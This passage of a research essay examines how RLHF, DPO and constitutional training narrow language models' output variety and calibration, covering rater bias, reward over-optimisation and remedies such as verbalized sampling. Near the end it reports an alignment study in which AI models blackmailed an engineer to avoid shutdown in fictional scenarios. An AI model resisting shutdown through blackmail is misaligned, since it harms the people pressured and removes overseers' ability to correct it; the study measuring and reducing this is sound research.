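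Almost any change in probabilities can be written as conditioning on something, so the formula for π* can't settle the dispute. Suppose training turns the 50/30/20 split between apple, pear and plum into 98/1/1. The original model would predict the same split if conditioned on an event that always accompanies apple, but accompanies pear only 1.7% of the time and plum 2.6%. It is more useful to check whether the condition is natural, such as "a helpful person wrote this", and whether the model then responds to new information as a predictor would.

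Some results are consistent with a chat model being a conditioned predictor. Li and colleagues found that base models' internal states were better for predicting chat models' text than chat models' internal states were for predicting base models' text. We would expect this if chat models write a subset of the text that base models could plausibly produce. The quick recovery of steerability also suggests that one-sided training can leave a model able to express other viewpoints.

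Other results fit a policy better than a predictor. A good predictor, told that a number came from a fair random draw, would spread its probability evenly, but post-trained models choose 7. The shared phrases also fit a policy that favours text it can continue safely, although a predictor of formulaic assistant replies would produce them too. The worse prediction of conversations is harder to interpret because the conversation datasets include users' messages and poor replies as well as good ones.

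SFT complicates both readings. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but it also made models worse at random choices, and training on one-sided labels made them almost impossible to steer on multiple-choice questions. A model fine-tuned only on individualist answers may be predicting its fine-tuning data correctly when it gives another individualist answer, but that answer is a bad prediction if the prompt says a collectivist is answering next. Researchers therefore can't tell from the training loss alone whether a model's probabilities are still forecasts of other people's text.

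## Tracing the narrowing to the preference data and the reward

In the formula for π*, two equally good poems keep their relative probabilities from the reference model if the reward model scores them equally. But the scores are learned from people's choices, and people may choose one poem for reasons other than quality, or disagree about which is better. The scores then differ slightly, and when β is small, even a slight difference makes the model produce the higher-scoring poem far more often than the other.

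### Raters who favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators favour familiar text even when a less familiar reply is just as good, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people come to like what they have often seen, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a measure of familiarity, they use a reply's log-probability under a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. The reward is then the reply's real quality, q(y), plus a bonus for being typical:

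R(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref(y)^(α/β), so the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all replies of equal quality, so it cancels among them. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power above one, which is the reference model at a lower temperature.

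Suppose a prompt asks for a joke about coffee, and the reference model tells one of three equally funny jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.1, the most common joke gets a reward only 0.09 higher than the rarest.

| β | Exponent | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
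| 0.025 | 5 | 92% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004% |

A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because a perfect record of the raters' choices includes their bias.

Zhang and colleagues say that any positive α sharpens the reference distribution. This is true if the same model defines typicality and serves as the reference for the KL penalty, but in RLHF the reference is usually the SFT model. The optimum for equally good replies is then proportional to π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β), and the two models may rank those replies differently. If SFT has reversed the order of the jokes to 20/30/50 while the base model still has 50/30/20, the optimum at α = β is about 34/31/34, which is more varied than the SFT model's distribution. A much smaller β would still collapse the distribution onto the joke with the highest probability under the base model.

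### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the reply with the higher average log-probability per token also got the higher helpfulness rating. It did so more often than chance, with α = 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base (standard error 0.07 for both). By these estimates, a reply that is one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, instead of 50%.

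That is decent evidence that a bias of this kind exists in HelpSteer, but much weaker evidence about how far the bias narrows a model, because the regression uses log-probability per token, while the formula for π* uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would penalize long replies absurdly. If each extra token lowered the total log-probability by one natural-log unit, a reply 100 tokens longer would lose 57 points of reward, when a gap of 2 already means an 88% preference.

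For a 200-token reply, a per-token weight of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-reply weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The exponent is then 1.03 at β = 0.1, 1.29 at β = 0.01 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. A bias of the measured size would therefore have almost no effect when the penalty is strong, but a large effect when it is very weak.

The regression on matched pairs may also credit typicality with effects that have other causes. Replies matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation, and a clear reply may be both better and more probable under a base model. Length could also confound the result, since the regression has no term for it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) shows how badly length can distort per-token scores. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict, so short texts look unpredictable just because they are short. One of their models answered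 a story prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 natural-log units per token without its prompt, compared with an average of about 2 for base-model stories. Scoring each story after its prompt, as they later did, reduces the problem.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses five base models and four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The test doesn't match replies on quality, so some of the agreement must reflect good replies being more probable than bad ones. The lowest figures, 51.6% to 56.4%, are for human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Yet in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, RLHF on this kind of data made summaries of the same post almost identical. Typicality therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause there, although a small bias can matter when β is low.

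Nik Khah and Bahreini had the Olmo 2 and Zephyr checkpoints write 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. These scores allow a more direct check of whether preference training pushes a model towards typical text. If it does, a base model should predict the DPO model's stories better than the SFT model's.

| Story writer | Olmo 2, surprise per token against base | Zephyr, surprise per token against base |
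|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| DPO model | −7.0% | −24.0% |

SFT made the stories more predictable, and DPO did not make them more so. But Olmo 2's finished model assigned distinctly higher probability to the DPO stories than to the SFT stories, so DPO did change the writing. DPO seems to have moved it towards a style learned in post-training rather than towards ordinary text. Ten prompts and two model families are too few to rule out typicality bias elsewhere, and the other family's base model is only a stand-in for the reference model in the formula. Still, one would not expect this pattern if typicality bias played the "central role" that Zhang and colleagues give it.

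### Biases the labels didn't supply

A reward model is usually built from a language model and can keep some of its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models built on Llama and Gemma score words related to agency (getting things done) and communion (getting on with others). For positively framed prompts, agency words rank higher in the Llama family and communion words in the Gemma family. The log-probabilities of the underlying language models show the same split, even before instruction tuning. Developers who start from different base models could therefore use identical preference labels and still train on different rewards.

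Reward scores can also correlate with how closely a reply matches a particular model's style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this by taking a reply's likelihood under one language model, subtracting its likelihood under a panel of others, and checking whether the difference correlates with the reward. The paper finds such correlations in leading reward models and in an older, weaker one. It suggests that reward models pick up the style of whichever models wrote or labelled their training data. Such a bias would pull a model trained on these rewards towards another model's habits, which may not be typical of human writing.

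A model that labels preference data may have typicality bias too. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets in *Verbalized Sampling*, and base models agreed with its choices 57.5% to 60.2% of the time, about as often as with HelpSteer's human raters. So either GPT-4 has a similar bias or the agreement mostly reflects response quality.

Post-training doesn't seem to make small model judges much more biased towards predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked each checkpoint which of two stories was better and adjusted the results for length. No trained judge shifted towards the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point compared with the base model, though the data can't exclude a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

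### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose a user asks which pet to get, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that recommends a dog while 40 prefer the one that recommends a cat. The Bradley–Terry model represents this split by making the dog reply's reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the optimal odds of the dog reply over the cat reply are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

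| β | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Only β = 1 preserves the split, and only because the reference is even.

Xiao and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that RLHF with a KL penalty amplifies majority-style replies, and named the effect preference collapse. It can occur even when the labels and the reward model contain no errors. Dierking and colleagues saw the same effect with a 75/25 mix of labels.

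Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 can match the raters' proportions regardless of the reference model's probabilities. The optimum is then proportional to exp(R), which gives 60/40 again. But when the model can generate any text, this change removes the reference model's protection against gibberish. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible replies, and each keeps some probability unless its reward is extremely low.

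The same labels, and so the same gap of 0.41, can also come from very different preferences. If all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, it hardly matters that the model almost never recommends cats. But if 60 dog lovers and 40 cat lovers each had a strong preference, the model now almost never gives 40% of people the answer they want. This is one reason for the view, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), that a single reward model can't adequately represent people with diverse preferences. The reward model has no information about who is asking, so even a language model that preserved the 60/40 split would recommend dogs to many of the cat lovers.

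Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) studied what a single reward model learns when raters judge by different criteria. This is one case of what they call hidden context, information that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, fitting one reward model to such raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

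A Borda count can put an option first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 60 raters eat meat and rank three dinner suggestions as steak, pasta, salad, while 40 vegetarians rank them as pasta, salad, steak. Steak beats each of the other two in 60% of comparisons. Pasta beats steak in 40% but beats salad every time. The win rates sum to 1.4 for pasta, 1.2 for steak and 0.4 for salad. If the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward for pasta is about 0.31 above the reward for steak. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the three options equal probability, the trained model recommends pasta about 95% of the time.

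Pasta may well be the best single suggestion for this group, but the result depends on the salad, which nobody ranked first. Without the salad, the dataset only compares steak with pasta. Steak wins 60 to 40, and the model recommends it 98% of the time. So which replies raters are shown can determine which one a model gives most often, even if no rater changes their mind.

### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

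A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of training on such scores. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the language models moved further from their starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. The two 2026 studies of reward models suggest that it remains a risk, because systematic errors persist in much newer ones.

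Small errors in the reward can easily turn an occasional phrase into a stock one. Suppose the reference model ends 5% of its replies with "I hope this helps!", and the reward model scores that ending 0.3 too high, perhaps because raters preferred the more polite replies in the training data. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of the ending by e³, or about 20, so the phrase ends 51% of replies. At β = 0.05, it ends 96%. Reward models also give higher scores to confident wording, which makes it more common in the same way.

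Such a phrase fits almost any reply, so the error makes answers to unrelated prompts more alike. Typicality bias and disagreement mainly affect the choice between replies to the same prompt. The OpenAI model that ended every story at a wedding party is an extreme example of what happens when a reward has the same effect across prompts.

Over-optimisation means a fall in real quality, which is distinct from a loss of variety. A model could exploit a reward model in many ways and remain varied, or it could become narrow under a reward with no errors, as in the dogs and cats example.

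Stock phrases can also come from imitation. Stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse have become a cliché of AI fiction. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If a phrase is already common in the SFT model's output, the reward has at most amplified it, so it is worth sampling that model before attributing the phrase to the reward.

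### Changing one part at a time

Each of these causes can leave a model with fewer kinds of reply after RLHF, so measuring the finished model can't separate them. A researcher has to change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed, including the SFT model and the optimiser.

| Change | Keep fixed | Result that would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the labels so that the more typical of two equally good replies wins half the time | Replies, reward model's starting weights, β | With typicality bias, variety returns among equally good replies |
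| Recruit raters who split 50/50 instead of 60/40 | Prompts, replies, β | With disagreement, contested prompts change most |
| Build the reward model from a different language model | Labels, β | A stock phrase that fades came from the reward model |

Changing β is the easiest experiment but the least specific, because all three explanations predict more variety under a stronger penalty. It can show only whether reward differences matter at all, and only if training gets close to the optimum. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a larger β left less variety, so something other than the reward was affecting the result.

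Some experiments have come close to this design. Lanchantin and colleagues kept DPO's loss and changed only how they chose the training pairs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for random personas, each with a name, a city and an occupation, and counted every correctly formatted reply as equally good. The original model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. Ordinary DPO on pairs of valid and invalid replies reduced variety. When the team added pairs in which a rare valid reply was preferred to a common one, the personas were up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO with fresh samples. The choice of pairs can therefore greatly affect variety under the same loss. But the team built those pairs to favour rare replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much narrowing ordinary human labels cause.

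Dierking and colleagues varied both the share of reversed labels and β, so their experiment comes closest to testing disagreement. But they reversed the label on a random subset of questions, whereas real raters disagree about the same question. With several raters per question, researchers could check whether the model becomes most one-sided on the questions that divided raters the most.

Typicality bias can also be checked without any training. A researcher can sample many replies of similar length from the reference model for one prompt, score them with the reward model, and plot the scores against the replies' total log-probabilities. The slope is α for whole replies, so dividing it by β gives the amount added to the exponent, with no need to convert from per-token figures. If the slope is close to zero but the scores still differ by many times β, the optimum will be narrow for some reason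 other than typicality.

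## Judging what constitutional training adds

If human raters are one source of narrowing, a developer might try getting labels elsewhere. In constitutional training, a language model produces the labels, along with example answers, by applying written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without using human labels about harm. People still labelled helpfulness, so the method replaced only part of the human feedback.

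### Imitating revised answers

The process starts with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Suppose someone asks it how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

1. The model answers, perhaps by recommending a hacking app.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. It writes that breaking into a network invades the neighbour's privacy.
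3. They ask for a rewrite, and the model produces an answer that advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and rewrite with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with the helpful model's ordinary answers to other requests.

Bai and colleagues call the resulting model SL-CAI. They trained it for one pass over roughly 730,000 revisions and 270,000 helpful answers. This stage uses the ordinary SFT loss and does not score replies.

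The answers came from a model already trained with RLHF, so any narrowing from that training can pass into SL-CAI, even though SL-CAI starts from pretrained weights. Having four revisions per prompt protects against this less than it might seem, because they are successive edits of a single answer. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the second revision differs from the first by only a few words.

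A longer list of principles might make the revisions more varied. Bai and colleagues state in a chart caption that it did, but in the main text they say only that they expect more varied behaviour and that they didn't study it quantitatively.

### Learning from a model's preferences

In the second stage, SL-CAI writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained one, receives the conversation, the two replies as options A and B, and a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing the reply a wise and polite person would give. The feedback model's probabilities for A and B, rescaled to sum to one, become the label. If it gives A 0.7 and B 0.1, the label is 0.875 for A.

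The team produced 182,831 of these comparisons and added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a single reward model on both sets, then used it to train SL-CAI with reinforcement learning. They call the result RL-CAI and describe every step after the labelling as identical to RLHF.

The constitution appears in neither objective, so a developer could replace every principle with its opposite without changing either loss function. If the KL penalty measures distance from SL-CAI, the optimum is the usual π*, with SL-CAI as the reference model. "Constitutional" describes where the training signal comes from, and anyone who claims that constitutional training narrows a model's output distribution needs to specify which stage narrows it.

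### Calibrated labels and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of the labels, but not of the finished model. On questions about which of two replies was more helpful, honest or harmless, the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. This fits the later evidence that base models are usually calibrated on short answers. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on labels rounded to 0 or 1.

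Calibrated labels don't make the trained model calibrated, because even an accurate reward can make a model overconfident when β is small.

When the team asked the feedback model to reason before choosing, its labels became poorly calibrated. The model usually stated in its reasoning which reply was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. The team therefore clamped the labels, raising any below a lower limit to that limit and reducing any above an upper limit to that limit. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the RL-CAI models learned to give more extreme replies.

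The formula for π* suggests why. The table assumes that two replies are equally likely under the reference model and that the reward model fits the label exactly.

| Label for the preferred reply | Reward gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 to 1 | about 10²⁰ to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | about a million to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |

Since only the ratio of reward gaps to β matters, clamping acts much like a larger β for the AI-labelled comparisons, while the human labels for helpfulness keep their full strength. Clamping also discards information, because a slightly better reply and a far better one can both get a label of 60%. At β = 0.1, even a 60% label leaves the other reply with less than 2% of the probability, so the target is less extreme but still narrow.

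### Reassurance in place of refusals

RL-CAI models that were trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful requests, or added a stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to such requests. Bai and colleagues treat this as over-optimisation of the reward. The repeated reassurance also makes replies to unrelated prompts more alike, as the wedding parties did.

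Training on human labels also produced stock replies. Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", because its raters had rewarded evasion. *SuperHF* describes models, trained on rewards without a constitution, that attached apologies to refusals, added irrelevant platitudes, or claimed to work in a technology company's support team. Changing the source of the labels seems to have changed which stock phrases the models used more than their tendency to use them, although nobody counted how often each phrase appeared.

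As remedies, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, drew on all 16 principles when labelling, and used soft or clamped labels. Replies seemed better and more varied to them, but they judged this by reading samples. Another option is a stronger KL penalty. In the *SuperHF* experiments, a penalty weight of 0.35 kept completions about as varied as the base model's but slightly lowered rewards.

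### How the models ranked

To compare their models, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold conversations and choose between two models' replies at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and converted them to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They charted the scores and described the models' ranking in the text.

| Model | Starting point | Harmlessness training | Harmlessness rank |
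|---|---|---|---|
| RL-CAI | SL-CAI | AI labels | 1 |
| Helpful and harmless RLHF | pretrained model | human labels | 2 |
| SL-CAI | pretrained model | revised answers | 3 |
| Helpful-only RLHF | pretrained model | none | 4 |

SL-CAI was less helpful than either RLHF model. RL-CAI was less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. Adding written reasoning to the labelling made RL-CAI slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

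Two other differences make it hard to attribute RL-CAI's lead to AI labels alone. RL-CAI had a supervised stage that the RLHF models lacked, so its lead could come partly from training on the revised answers. The instructions to raters had also changed. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked only which reply was more or less harmful, which probably favoured evasive replies. In the new comparisons, it told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless, so the RLHF model was judged by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet.

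The rankings also don't show how varied each model's replies were. For another measure of harm, the team sampled 256 replies from each model to each of 64 prompts, but it reported only their average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Computing the embedding distance between those replies would have shown whether RL-CAI's were less varied than those of SL-CAI or RLHF.

### One labeller instead of many

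One model with one prompt applies much the same standard every time, whereas human raters differ in their standards and mistakes. This consistency could narrow or broaden the target distribution. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt refusal to a gentle one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If the labelling model applies its principle in a way that favours gentleness and gives the gentle reply 90%, the gap becomes 2.2 in favour of the gentle reply. If it rates both replies equally acceptable and gives each 50%, the gap disappears, and π* keeps the reference model's proportions.

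Drawing a principle at random for each label brings back some disagreement between labels. If 12 of 16 principles lead to a label of 80% for the gentle refusal and the other four lead to 30%, the labels average 67.5%. The reward model doesn't receive the principle behind each label, so it averages over conflicting principles just as it averages over raters who disagree.

Noise and bias also have different effects. If 100 people choose at random between two equally good replies, the split will often be about 55 to 45 by chance. A labelling model with a slight bias toward one style might also give 55%. Either way, the reward gap is 0.2, and at β = 0.1 one reply gets 88% of the probability. But the chance error favours different styles on different prompts, and it would shrink with more raters. The labelling model's bias favours the same style on every prompt, however many labels it produces,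 so a phrase can spread to unrelated replies.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite, but gives no test to support it. If people favour familiar text, "low-bias" understates the bias in their feedback.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tests the effect of label noise. It simulates a group of annotators with language models and adds random errors to their labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the simulated group did, but its labels varied little. Training on the single prompt's labels showed no over-optimisation, whereas training on human labels or the simulated group's labels did. Over-optimisation was strongest with 13 simulated annotators and added errors, and also seemed to occur with the errors alone. The amount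 of noise in the labels therefore affects training, but over-optimisation is a fall in quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether cleaner labels produce more varied replies.

### AI and human labels from the same starting point

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the controlled comparison that the Anthropic experiment lacked. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for training with a model's preference labels. For each task, they took one small SFT model from Google's PaLM 2 family and trained it against two reward models, one fitted to human labels and the other to labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. The labelling prompt contained rating instructions instead of a constitution, so the study tests AI labels in general.

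Human evaluators then compared the results. The first two rows below show the percentage of comparisons won against the SFT model, and the last shows the percentage of replies the evaluators judged harmless.

| Task | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, evaluators preferred each model about equally often. The advantage in harmlessness is statistically significant and can't be due to the different starting points that complicate Anthropic's result.

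Lee and colleagues also measured how often the model's labels agreed with people's. On summaries, agreement reached 78% with the best prompt, which they compared with an estimate that human annotators agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotators had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement fell to 62.7% with the smallest labelling model.

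Some of the errors were systematic. The labelling models, especially the small ones, were biased by the order of the two replies, so the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives 80% to whichever reply comes first, each reply averages 50%, which removes the order bias. Averaging does not remove a bias toward certain wording.

Equal win rates don't imply equal variety, since a model could win 71% of comparisons with one summary repeated or with many different ones. The study's main measures are of quality. Its one hint about wording is that several of the AI-feedback model's summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post asked no such question. Nobody has checked whether this ending was common. The team also had people rank 70 pairs of summaries blind and found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

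*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that Murthy and colleagues (2025) found that both RLHF and RLAIF reduce a model's ability to capture the range of concepts in human responses. If so, using AI labels doesn't prevent the loss of variety, but the finding doesn't show which kind of label reduces variety more.

### Training a character

Later methods use constitutions to shape a model's personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 constitutions for characters with traits such as humor, lovingness and sarcasm. Each constitution had about ten first-person statements. They applied each one to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

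Their preference stage comes first. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its context, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the other model's as rejected. The loss includes a small SFT term on the preferred answers, which helps stop their probability from falling along with that of the rejected answers.

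The next stage is SFT on 12,000 transcripts that the model writes about itself after DPO. Of these, 10,000 are reflections written in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a biography of itself, and 2,000 are conversations between two copies of the model. Because the model is imitating its own text, this stage can do little to restore variety that DPO has removed. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations far more varied than the reflections and say that including them reduced "model collapse", but they report no measurement of variety or collapse.

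They did measure how strongly each model favours different traits. They offered a model two of about 150 traits, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge model guess which it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices they computed an Elo score for each trait. After training on the loving constitution, the scores were much more spread out. A wider spread means the model's choices vary less, because two traits with equal scores each win half the time, while a trait with a 400-point lead wins 91% of the time.

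The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. They shared a constitution and a teacher, and either could have caused this. The result concerns similarity between models, not variety within one.

In another test, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The trained models stayed in character more often than models that had only been given the character in a prompt. The researchers count this as robustness. It could also be seen as a loss of steerability, because the models followed the prompt less, though an instruction to be one's real self is arguably a request for the default character.

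### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. The earlier one was a list of separate principles, while Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains what values the company wants Claude to have and why. The new constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which also reports that Richard Weiss had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and that Anthropic confirmed using this document in training. The recitation shows that training made that text very probable, but it is little evidence of how varied the model's other replies are.

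In its announcement, Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to produce four kinds of data:

- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses in line with its values
- rankings of possible responses

The first three suit supervised training and the last suits preference training, but the announcement doesn't assign them to training stages or report any measurements of Claude's outputs.

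### Documents about the principles

In the later study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) first trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They then applied SFT on chat transcripts and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning. The document stage is supervised. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes its own training objective as standard next-token prediction.

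Kutasov and colleagues tested the models in fictional scenarios where an AI system could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The blackmail rate is a coarse measure of the output distribution because it is the total probability of one kind of reply to a narrow set of prompts. It doesn't measure how varied the other replies are.

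Their work on SFT data shows how much revision can matter. They had Claude write advice for users facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%. The loss was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the difference in the text.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently tested the document stage and found its effects fragile. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships' crews according to a charter, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with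 ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. As in the experiments with one-sided value questions, a small amount of SFT changed the model's default behavior without erasing the alternative.

The training method used after the documents also mattered. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The reward can't have favoured profit directly, because both motives led to the same choice on every training problem. Kutasov and colleagues found more lasting effects, but they used different documents, models and rewards, so the two results don't directly conflict.

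### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have applied SFT, RLHF and constitutional training to the same base model and measured variety or calibration. Bai and colleagues had all three kinds of model but compared their quality. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of AI labels, but variety wasn't one of their main measures. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measures how similar replies are after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but doesn't include a constitutional stage. It finds that after SFT, replies to most prompts already have an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and that the later stages add little. If constitutional training follows the same pattern, fine-tuning on the revised answers would affect variety more than the later training on AI labels.

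A suitable experiment would start from one base model and produce three SFT models:

| SFT data | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Answers by many people | the usual human baseline |
| A teacher model's answers, without principles | the effect of imitating one model |
| The same teacher's answers, revised under a constitution | the effect of the principles |

Each SFT model would then be the starting point for three separate reinforcement learning runs: one with human labels, one with AI labels based on the constitution, and one with AI labels from a plain request to pick the better reply. The three runs from each SFT model would use the same prompts, pairs of replies and initial reward model weights. This would produce nine models to compare with the three SFT models and the base model.

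A fairer comparison would train each model at several values of β and compare models at equal KL divergence from their SFT model. Using the same β for every model wouldn't be enough, because clamped labels produce much smaller reward gaps than one-sided labels do. Collecting several human ratings per pair would also show whether the AI labels are more one-sided than human ratings.

To measure variety, researchers could sample at least 16 replies per prompt at temperature 1 and measure their similarity within and across prompts. To measure calibration, they could sample 50 answers per factual question and group them by meaning. The prompts should include harmful requests, which the constitution covers, and stories and trivia, which it mostly doesn't. A loss of variety only on harmful requests might mean that the model refuses them consistently, but a similar loss in the stories would mean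 that training had also reduced variety in behaviour the principles don't cover. Repeating the AI-labelled runs with a different labelling model would show whether the loss of variety, or a particular stock phrase, came from the labeller.

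## Restoring variety and calibration

A developer can often improve a narrow or overconfident model without knowing which stage of training made it so. Remedies range from changing how people sample from the model, which takes the fewest resources, to retraining it, which takes the most. Methods that don't change the weights can only use information that remains in the model's probabilities.

### Raising the temperature

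Raising the temperature requires no retraining and works well when training has only sharpened the model's probabilities. It fails when a good answer has become nearly as improbable as nonsense. For example, suppose a model names a cat by choosing a single token. Luna has a probability of 99.9%, Max has one in a million, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens have one in a hundred million each.

| Temperature | Luna | Max | Unsuitable tokens, together |
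|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 0.007% | 32% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.009% | 91% |

Raising the temperature to T = 2 makes Max about 90 times as likely, but the model then writes nonsense nine times in ten. No temperature gives Max more than about one chance in 10,000, because there are so many unsuitable tokens. Top-p sampling doesn't help either, since p = 0.95 leaves only Luna at T = 1 and mostly nonsense at T = 2.

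Lanchantin and colleagues tried higher temperatures on the model that kept naming its characters Astrid. Quality fell sharply, and they concluded that raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model that always tells the same joke may still be able to produce others when prompted for them. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this technique verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the probabilities the model wrote.

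Verbalized sampling can work even if the model is as narrow as before. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is a single joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes. Even if the model wrote the same list every time, with equal probabilities, random picks from it would produce five different jokes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues reported that verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing.

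Part of the benefit probably comes simply from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for different numbers of answers at a time and found that asking for all of them at once gave the most varied set.

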